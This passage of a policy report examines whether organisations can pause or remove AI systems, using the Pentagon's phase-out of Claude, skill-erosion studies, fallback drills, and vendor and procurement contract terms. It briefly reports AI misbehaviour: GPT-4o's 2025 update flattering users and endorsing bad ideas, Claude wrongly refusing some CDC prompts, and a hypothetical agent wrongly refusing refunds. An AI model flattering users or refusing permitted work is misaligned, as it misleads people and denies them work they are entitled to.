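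Incidents can also fall because less work is being done. If a rule requiring two reviews halves both the number of changes and the number of incidents, each change is as risky as before. The rule may still be worth having, but it sacrifices far more work than making each change safer would.

The Safety Mag calls the 90-day reset a large-scale experiment in putting human checks back into AI-assisted development, but a scientific experiment would have required Amazon to introduce the reviews first on a randomly chosen half of the 335 systems and compare them with the rest. Even then, there would probably be too few severe incidents in 90 days to show whether the reviews worked. If there were three in the half with extra reviews and six in the other half, a result at least that favourable would occur by luck about one time in four, even if the reviews had no effect. With 30 and 60 minor faults,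 a result at least that favourable would occur by luck roughly one time in a thousand. A company that wants to know whether a restriction works should therefore count small faults and near-misses as well as outages.

It should also record which changes involved AI. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate", and nobody can apply that standard without counting faults in both AI-written and human-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared the two in December 2025 using 470 proposed changes to open-source projects. It found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written code, Nolan reports. Those results are a year old and cover flaws found in review, many of which would never have caused an outage.

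Netskope's data come closest to a before-and-after measure of leaks. Its average customer had 223 violations of data policy a month involving generative AI, twice as many as a year earlier, but staff were sending six times as many prompts. The rate per prompt therefore fell by two thirds during a year in which staff moved to employer-managed accounts. This is encouraging for restrictions that come with a replacement, but the average customer still had twice as many violations to deal with.

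## Can an organisation remove a system it depends on?

Samsung banned outside chatbots after its engineers had used one for only a few weeks. The US military, by contrast, had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 when President Trump ordered the model's removal in February 2026, and it kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the order. The removal is the best public test so far of whether a large organisation can give up an AI system it relies on.

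A dispute over contract terms, not an incident, caused the removal. The case is therefore good evidence about dependence but has little bearing on whether organisations stop unsafe systems.

The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, was discussing a new use of Claude on its internal AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate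 what AI makes possible.

The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote in March that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

The court found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with the model once the Pentagon had a copy on its own systems. Anthropic cannot then see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and it can restrict use only through the contract. The Pentagon could therefore choose its own timetable for removing the model, which most deployers cannot do. A retailer that reaches a model through the vendor's service could lose access within hours if the two fell out. Amodei had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move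 to another vendor.

### From the order to the last system

On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that the company would be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. The six months would have ended on August 27.

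A memo in early March then gave the whole department 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and required contractors to stop using Claude on Pentagon work. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption, and only for critical operations with no workable alternative.

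Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the March memo moved the deadline to September 2, and that a nearly identical memo of April 2 restarted the 180 days and moved it to September 29. The April memo left out the March memo's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable risk, probably because a court had temporarily blocked the designation a week earlier.

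Passing the order down took much of this time. The Air Force issued its own instructions, less than a page long, on May 21, seven weeks after the April memo. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors on July 9, 98 days into the 180, although some had heard earlier. The contractors had until August 1 to report every use of Claude, which was difficult because software bought from one company might rely on Claude through another.

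Some people were also waiting for the order to be lifted. In March, Air Force Times (2026) carried a Reuters report that some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and that the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in expectation of a settlement. Contractors were wondering whether to dismantle their Claude-based systems or leave them easy to restore. Keeping a system easy to restore is sensible when a court might overturn the order, but delaying its removal would be dangerous if the reason for removal were a serious fault.

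Before the order, an official admitted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

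On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, the Pentagon said its use of Claude had ended. If so, the removal took a little over seven months, slower than Hegseth had demanded but much faster than Saunders had feared.

The 90% is a rough figure from Michael, an official on one side of the dispute, and he did not say whether he meant systems, users or tasks. Organisations usually move their simplest systems first, so the last 10% could take far more than 10% of the work.

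### When did Maven switch?

Maven Smart System is a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, made by the software company Palantir. It was probably the military's most important use of Claude. Accounts conflict about when it changed models.

The Marine Corps dropped Claude early. A colonel told Janes, a defence publication, on March 20 that the service would not be using it in Maven. But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on June 8 that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven late that month.

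The first three accounts can all be true if one service stopped early and the rest of Maven followed in June or July. The BBC's sources are harder to reconcile with Michael's account. Michael may have meant the work people do in Maven, while the sources meant software that remained inside it. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and Reuters reported that the company would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some of these parts might have kept calling the old model after most users had switched. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without access to the system.

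A deployer can check whether anything still uses the old model by counting requests to it. For example, a retailer could announce that its agent is gone while a forgotten overnight job still sends 50 complaints to the old model. If the retailer revokes the old model's key and watches for failed requests for a full month, it will also catch jobs that run only at the end of the month.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on October 11 that Claude had already been replaced with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men have reasons to call the change a success, and neither published any measurements.

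An anonymous official was less positive, telling Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of the government's platform, such as having no way to build agents, so the comparison does not measure the effect of losing Claude.

### Why the model was the easy part

A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." A program that sends requests to one model can usually send them to another, and most of the work was in everything around the model.

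Security approval was one cause of delay, because any replacement had to pass reviews before it could run on a classified network. Until recently, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months". A deployer can get a second model approved before it needs one.

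Staff also had to move each integration separately. A prompt that produces a table with one model may produce a paragraph with another, and the next program in the chain may be unable to read it. Developers told Reuters that they would lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data.

The least visible problem was that users had learned which of Claude's answers to double-check, as people do after months of working with a model. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worries that users will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

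Suppose Claude gets 5% of summaries wrong and experienced analysts catch 80% of the errors, so that 1% of summaries are wrong and unnoticed. If the same analysts catch only half of a new model's errors, the new model needs an error rate of 2% to match that. A more accurate model could therefore be more dangerous for the first few months. These figures are invented, but a deployer could measure the real ones by inserting known errors into a sample of summaries and counting how many its staff catch.

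The Pentagon may have had an easier job removing Claude than some future deployers will have with their systems. Kahn described Claude as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and it was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. An organisation replacing an agent would also have to hand over its unfinished tasks, stored memory and permissions.

### Agencies that stopped within hours

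Civilian agencies were much quicker. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access to Claude on February 27, the day of the order, and the General Services Administration, which handles government purchasing, withdrew Anthropic's models from its shared AI platform. The Treasury took about a week. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, most agencies that ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products did so within hours.

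FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the health department had given Claude to all its staff only in December, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year. When the department disabled Claude, it kept users' history. But the court record shows that it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" on March 2, after the decision to switch Claude off. The department could leave this check until after the decision because Claude was new and mostly helped individuals with their work. A hospital that did the same with a system for ordering drugs could hurt patients.

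Several of these actions were only pauses. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until it received further guidance, and a nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used Claude. Their speed shows only how fast an agency can block a website. No agency has published figures on how much work it lost or how many people turned to private accounts.

The civilian agencies and the Pentagon received the same presidential order, so the difference in speed probably reflects how much each had built on Claude. That fits Collingridge's dilemma, but the outcome is less discouraging than the dilemma suggests, because the Pentagon did manage to stop using Claude.

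Removing Claude took the Pentagon seven months, compared with half an hour to switch off the agent in the retailer's illustration. That delay would be much more worrying if the reason for the removal had been a dangerous fault. If the Pentagon had found that Claude was inventing details in intelligence reports, it would have had to keep using a model it knew to be faulty, restrict it severely, or do without it. The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable risk in March and still relied on Claude during a war. Either it depended on Claude too much to act on the risk, or officials did not really believe in the risk, as Judge Rita Lin concluded in the California case.

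### What the courts left in force

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. The courts reached opposite results within a month.

Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. She also said the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

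The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25, it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) says the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that military operations might fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

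| Measure | Ruling | Position after September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | The California court barred agencies from carrying it out | Civilian agencies may use Claude but don't have to |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The California court struck it down | No longer in force |
| First designation (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The California court struck it down | No longer in force |
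| Second designation (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | In force, and keeps Anthropic out of military contracts |
| The Pentagon's own choice to stop using Claude | Neither court prevented it | The Pentagon may use other vendors |

The two courts may have had different kinds of shutdown in mind. Lin asked whether Anthropic could access the Pentagon's systems and switch off a model, and found that it could not. A model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, without anyone intervening. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A military user has good reason to worry about refusals, but can look for them by testing a model before using it.

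The rulings made little difference to the removal, because by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Pentagon's deadline was four days away and most of the work was done. But the litigation did create confusion about what contractors had to remove. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the California court the first designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a general tool to write software, even for a national security system. The Pentagon's memos were much broader. The section on contracts and procurement covers the purchasing rules that followed.

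### Can people still do the work?

The Pentagon replaced one AI with others, so its experience does not show whether people could have done the work instead. The only reported sign of people taking over is that one official told Reuters staff were doing some of Claude's tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel.

Sankar's figures suggest how hard it would be to return fully to planning without AI. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Planning that many strikes every day without AI would take at least 500 planners, assuming ten working days in the two weeks. The military would have to find those planners or carry out fewer strikes. Sankar sells the software, so the true gap may be smaller.

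Michael's main lesson was that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several models protects the Pentagon if it quarrels with a vendor or if one model falls behind. It gives less protection against a fault they all share, such as a weakness to instructions hidden in documents. The Pentagon would then have to fall back on people or older software, and people may have lost the skill to do the work.

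The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used.

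The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for factors such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

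However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI, and the number of colonoscopies in the study also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the lower detection rate. He also thought three months was a very short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

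The results with AI support this doubt. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so one would expect the rate to have risen. Perhaps the doctors had become worse at looking even with help, but tired staff or a different mix of patients would also lower detection both with and without the AI.

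If the AI was the cause, the result is rather alarming for anyone planning a fallback, because these doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the later period and this regular practice did not protect them. They may have lost concentration more than skill, because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. Concentration might come back in days, whereas skill could take months of training, and the study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell.

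In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off various automatic systems. The pilots' skill at handling the controls was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. By analogy, a retailer's staff may still write a good reply to a customer but miss that 30 similar complaints came from the same fraudster.

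*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of an accounting firm that stopped using its software for fixed assets such as machinery. The accountants had relied on the software so heavily that they no longer fully understood the work, and this loss went largely unacknowledged while the software was running. The study covers only one firm, and the software was much simpler than a language model, but the case is closer to the retailer's situation than a cockpit is.

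### What a fallback drill would measure

An organisation can test its fallback by switching the AI off for a set time. During this fallback drill, staff or older software do the work while someone measures the results.

The retailer would first time how long the switch takes. If the staff need logins that expired a year ago, a switch planned to take less than an hour may take two days. The retailer would also list the tasks that nobody can do and the systems that stop working without the agent's output. The Pentagon's contractors had to discover many such dependencies after the order, under a deadline.

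The next issue is capacity. The retailer receives 10,000 complaints a week, or about 1,430 a day. If the drill shows that its staff can handle 900 a day, about 530 will be left over each day. A 48-hour repair would leave just over 1,000 complaints waiting, which the agent could clear when it returned. A seven-month replacement like the Pentagon's would leave more than 110,000. The team would be an adequate fallback for a pause but far too small for a withdrawal, so the retailer should decide which it is testing.

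Quality is harder to measure, because staff can clear a queue quickly by approving everything. The drill needs complaints with known answers, including some fraudulent ones, mixed in with the real work. It also needs a baseline from before the agent was deployed, or at least from an earlier drill. An 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, requires about 820 cases in the baseline and another 820 in the drill. The retailer could collect that many in a day if it had enough people to check them, but a small clinic might need a year.

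A drill that staff know about in advance will make them look better prepared than they are, since they can read the manual the night before. A short drill also misses the tiredness that sets in during the second week. But a surprise drill on all 10,000 complaints would harm real customers if the fallback failed. The retailer could start with a tenth of the complaints and keep the agent ready to take them back.

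It could also have people permanently handle a small share of complaints. A 5% share would be 500 a week, enough to keep several employees in practice and to keep comparing their work with the agent's. It is unknown whether 5% is enough to preserve their skill, and the Polish doctors' results are a reason to keep testing the employees.

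## Do contracts and procurement rules let the customer stop?

A retailer that uses a model through the vendor's service depends heavily on its contract, unlike the Pentagon, which ran its own copy of Claude.

Buying access to a model doesn't oblige a customer to use it, so the retailer can revoke its agent's key on the day it finds a fault. The contract sets out how long the retailer must keep paying, whether it can return to an older version of the model, and whether the vendor has to help it investigate the fault or leave the service. It also sets out when the vendor may cut off the retailer's access.

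### Two vendors' terms compared

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their standard terms for business customers. Very large customers can negotiate different terms, but a mid-sized retailer will probably sign something close to the standard ones. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. It covers only the main agreements, and individual orders can add to them.

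| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves without giving a reason | At any time, on notice | No general right before the agreed term ends |
| Vendor leaves without giving a reason | On 30 days' notice | No general right |
| Either side leaves over a serious breach | After 30 days, if the other has not put it right | The same |
| Minimum spending | None, though the vendor may require prepayment | If agreed, the customer cannot cancel it |
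| Vendor suspends the customer | Risk to the service, broken rules, a legal ban, unpaid fees, a large rise in costs, or loss of a supplier | Legal requirement, broken rules, unpaid fees or a security emergency |
| Fixed model version | No promise | No promise |
| Notice of incidents involving the model | No promise | No promise |
| Logs and audits | No promise | A yearly security audit report, on request |
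| Customer's data | Destroyed on request, with some exceptions | Deleted within 30 days of the end, with some exceptions |
| Help with leaving | No promise | No promise |
| Usual limit on damages | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |

OpenAI has since replaced this text. The current version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. It seems to keep the main points. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes a rule that fees are non-refundable, and its machine-written summary lists the non-cancellable minimum and the 30-day deletion.

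The two contracts differ most in how they can be ended. The retailer can end Anthropic's on any day by email, but with OpenAI it has to wait until the term on its order form ends, and it must give notice at least 30 days before any renewal. However, Anthropic can also end its agreement without a reason on 30 days' notice, and OpenAI's terms don't give OpenAI that right. A deployer without a fallback might reasonably prefer OpenAI's contract.

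A vendor whose model is faulty may not be in breach of either contract. Both make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suits the customer's purpose. Anthropic supplies its service "as is", while OpenAI warrants that its service will match the documentation in all material respects. If the refund agent misread a promotion, the retailer could use OpenAI's warranty only by showing that the error contradicted the documentation, and OpenAI would then have 30 days to fix it.

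OpenAI's text lets a customer leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do. OpenAI must email the customer about such an update, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, which is hardly enough time to test a replacement. A customer that decides to leave must give 30 days' written notice. Any unpaid minimum falls due at once when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause", and it is unclear from the text whether leaving after such an update counts.

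A customer has little protection if the vendor suspends its access. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models because of a US government order that arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the withdrawal the same day. The company's other models stayed available. Under its present terms, Anthropic accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension. Its general limit on damages also excludes the cost of buying substitute services, so the customer would have to pay for any replacement.

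Neither main agreement requires the vendor to tell customers that a model has misbehaved elsewhere. Personal data is an exception in Europe, where data protection law requires a company that handles such data for a customer to report a breach without undue delay. OpenAI (2025) covers personal data in a separate addendum to its agreement. But if a hundred retailers found that the same model approved fraudulent refunds, and no personal data had leaked, nobody would have to warn other retailers using it.

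A deployer that runs its own program around the model can keep its own logs, but one that buys a finished agent has to negotiate access to them. The buyer should also export its records before ending the contract, because neither main agreement guarantees their return in a usable format.

A customer who reads only the main agreement, and only once, can also miss terms that apply. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a separate document last updated on November 13, override the main agreement wherever the two conflict.

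### OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model began flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI said its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

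OpenAI's decision protected people whether or not they had noticed the fault, and customers did not have to do anything. Customers acting separately could not have protected everyone as quickly. But a firm that noticed the fault on the Saturday could not go back to the earlier version in ChatGPT by itself, so it could only stop using the model and wait.

On August 7 that year, OpenAI used the same control to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5. Many customers disliked the change, some because they missed the older model's manner and others because they had built working routines around it. After a day of complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would get GPT-4o back, and it returned within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date.

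The two episodes show that a rollback depends on whoever controls which versions are available. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because of public anger, but a single retailer whose agent worked better on last year's model could not count on the same response.

### Fixed versions and retirement dates

Developers who use a model through a vendor's programming interface usually have more control than chatbot users. They can often choose a dated version, which the vendor leaves unchanged until retiring it. The April update went to ChatGPT, so businesses that had built software on a dated version of GPT-4o kept the behaviour they had tested.

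A fixed version protects the deployer only until the supplier retires it. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and OpenAI gave developers about three months to stop using its GPT-4.5 preview. Once a version is retired, the deployer can't return to it, even with a good rollback procedure.

Notice alone may not give a customer time to check the replacement. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on what private buyers can borrow from government contracts, recommends pairing notice with access to the successor and the right to run one's own tests. The retailer might need three weeks to run old complaints through the new model, two weeks to rewrite instructions that no longer work, and three weeks for staff to learn its typical mistakes. That takes 56 of the 60 days,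 so the successor must be available at or near the start of the notice period. If it arrives on day 30, the retailer will have to use it with real customers before finishing these checks.

A contractual right to keep one version of a model can also preserve a fault. A customer who used such a right to keep the flattering version of GPT-4o would have been worse off. A good clause would let the customer refuse ordinary updates but let the vendor withdraw a dangerous version quickly. The contract would have to define "dangerous", since a vendor might otherwise describe an expensive old model as a safety problem.

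### What European public buyers can ask for

Public bodies have an advantage over the retailer, because they can write terms into the tender before any vendor bids. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provides them with ready-made text. High-risk systems are those the EU's AI Act regulates strictly because they could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights.

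Under these clauses, the supplier must build the system so that staff can ignore, override or reverse its output, and can halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. If a benefits system stops in the middle of a payment run, for example, somebody needs to know which people it has already paid.

The supplier must also ensure that the system records events automatically, and must hand over the logs it holds when the contract ends. Real-time access to the logs is optional, so a buyer who wants to catch a fault early has to select it. If the supplier has reason to think that the system no longer meets the clauses, it must immediately correct the system and inform the buyer, even if the buyer hasn't complained. This duty could cover a fault first discovered at another customer. The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover such faults.

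The buyer may audit the supplier once a year, and after any change that affects whether the system meets the requirements. If the audit finds a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for repair, and a supplier that misses it is in default. The buyer can demand its own data at any time in a common file format, and can require the supplier to destroy its copies and prove it has done so.

However, the clauses do not cover ending the contract, suspending payment during a pause, keeping an older version available or helping the buyer move to another supplier. They are a schedule to a longer agreement, which has to deal with these matters. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that the official commentary gives little help with fitting the two together. A town council that copied the clauses into a weak contract would be able to stop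 the system, but might go on paying for it for a year afterwards.

Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the EU model clauses as non-binding templates, so nobody has to use them. The European Commission says they do not reflect its official position. Its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also include a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk.

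### Switching under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act is binding and fills part of this gap. Its rules on switching between cloud services have applied to both private and public customers since September 2025. They cover software delivered over the internet, which should include many AI services, but legislators wrote the definitions with cloud computing in mind, so some cases will be arguable.

Under the Act as adopted in 2023, a provider may require no more than two months' notice before a customer begins to switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running. If meeting the 30-day deadline is technically impossible, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. After the transfer, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge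 for the switch itself.

The Act's definition of switching charges leaves out penalties for ending a contract early, so a customer may be free to take its data elsewhere but still have to pay for the rest of the year. A customer that switches receives its data but not the model. The retailer could take its customer conversations to a new vendor, but it would have to rewrite its instructions and test how the new model behaves.

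Mondaq's *EU Data Act new model contract terms and standard clauses* describes three sets of standard clauses that put the Act's rules into contract language. They cover switching and exit, termination, and security and business continuity. The clauses are optional, but the rights in the Act apply whether or not a contract includes them.

### What the US government requires of itself and its vendors

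The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for how federal agencies manage money and technology, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, comes closest to a duty to stop, because agencies must safely discontinue high-impact uses of AI that don't comply with its minimum practices. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight, and agencies had a year to apply them.

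An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. This exception is sensible because stopping a system that nobody can replace might hurt the people it serves. But it also gives the agencies that depend most on an AI system the strongest grounds for keeping it.

M-25-22, which covers purchasing, tells agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, for example by making sure that they can move data and models, that knowledge is transferred, and that prices are clear. Both memoranda bind agencies, not companies, so a vendor has to help an agency leave only if the contract requires it.

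The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, has been writing such a contract term. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. Industry objected, and GSA published a narrower version in June. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft covered only language models that process government data and exempted those built into common commercial products such as word processors.

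The June draft usefully distinguished the company that develops a model from those that host it, adapt it or deliver the finished product, and it required the main contractor to pass specific duties down to each. A retailer whose software supplier buys its model from someone else has the same supply-chain problem, because the supplier's promise is worth little if the supplier can't get the same promise from the model's developer.

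The draft was less useful on the cost of ending a contract. A contractor would owe reasonable decommissioning costs if the agency ended the contract because the contractor had failed, after written notice, to fix a breach of the government's "unbiased AI principles". Under these principles, models should be truthful and historically accurate and should not favour ideological dogmas. An agent that deleted records or leaked data might not breach any of them, in which case this provision would not make the contractor pay for its removal.

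GSA released the final clause at the start of October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency adopted it as a deviation from the normal purchasing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Zava's suggestions about successor access and testing come from this clause.

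GSA's bargaining power already shows in a contract from the same vendor the retailer might use. On April 30, 2026, it approved a government version of OpenAI's services agreement with several changes:

- The government can cancel a minimum commitment where federal purchasing rules let it end a contract.
- OpenAI can suspend an agency only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency. A government addendum mentions suspension for breaking the rules as well, but sends any dispute to the government's own procedure.
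- OpenAI must keep performing the contract while a dispute is under way.
- No material reduction in the service takes effect without the government's consent.
- If OpenAI discontinues a service, the government gets a refund for the unused part.

This is evidence that vendors can offer better exit terms, at least to a customer as large as the US government. The consent rule also poses the danger described above, because a safety fix that removes a feature might count as a material reduction.

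| Instrument | What it contributes to stopping | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Stop button, logs, correction of faults, data handover | Nobody, until a buyer and supplier sign them |
| EU Data Act | Notice of at most two months, help with switching, data retrieval | Providers of the services it covers |
| Data Act standard clauses | Contract wording for those rights | Nobody, until the parties sign them |
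| M-25-21 | Duty to end non-compliant high-impact uses | Federal agencies, subject to waivers |
| M-25-22 | Protection against dependence on one vendor | Federal agencies when they buy |
| GSA's AI clause | Notice of model changes, access to the successor, buyer-run tests | Contractors whose contracts include it |

### A fault on day 1

Suppose the retailer has committed to spend €240,000 a year (€20,000 a month) with its vendor, and the contract has a 60-day notice period. Four months into the year, on what we'll call day 1, the retailer discovers that its agent has been wrongly refusing refunds.

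The customer revokes the agent's key the same morning and gives notice that afternoon. The refusals stop on day 1, but the contract runs until day 60. Staff take over the complaints at a cost of €25,000 a month, or €200,000 for the remaining eight months.

After an early exit, the retailer still pays for the two months of notice if its spending commitment ends with the contract, or for all eight months if the commitment survives. If the fault costs the retailer more per month than the figure in the table's last column, stopping is cheaper than carrying on until the end of the year.

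| What the contract provides | Fees owed after day 1 if the retailer stops | Stopping is cheaper if the fault costs the retailer more than |
|---|---|---|
| The full commitment survives | €160,000 | €25,000 a month |
| The commitment ends after the 60 days | €40,000 | €10,000 a month |
| The retailer may leave after 30 days if the vendor fails to repair a breach | €20,000 | €7,500 a month |
| Fees stop on day 1 for a serious fault | Nothing | €5,000 a month |

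If the retailer must pay the full commitment even after stopping, it owes €160,000 either way, so it should ignore the fee and compare the cost of the fault with the cost of the staff. Suppose the wrongful refusals cost customers €60,000 a month but cost the retailer only €12,000 in complaints and lost sales. A retailer that counts only its own losses would stop under any of the last three contracts. Under the first, it would be free to stop but would carry on harming customers, because the commitment makes that cheaper.

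If the retailer investigates for three weeks before giving notice under the second contract, it pays another €14,000 in fees. It would do better to give notice on day 1 and withdraw it if the vendor repairs the fault, but the contract must allow this.

Vendors can fairly object to the last contract in the table, because they offer discounts in return for commitments and may reserve computing capacity to meet them. A customer who regretted the deal could also call any mistake a serious fault, though an independent assessor could decide disputed cases. If one customer in ten used the serious-fault clause each year and the vendor lost €120,000 each time, it would need to charge each customer about €12,000 more a year, or 5% of the fee. The actual increase would be lower, because the vendor could sell the freed capacity elsewhere.

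The retailer could also commit to buying less. If it halved its commitment under the first contract and bought the rest as needed, the fees it still owed on day 1 would fall from €160,000 to €80,000, though it would probably lose some of its discount.

### Testing whether the clauses work

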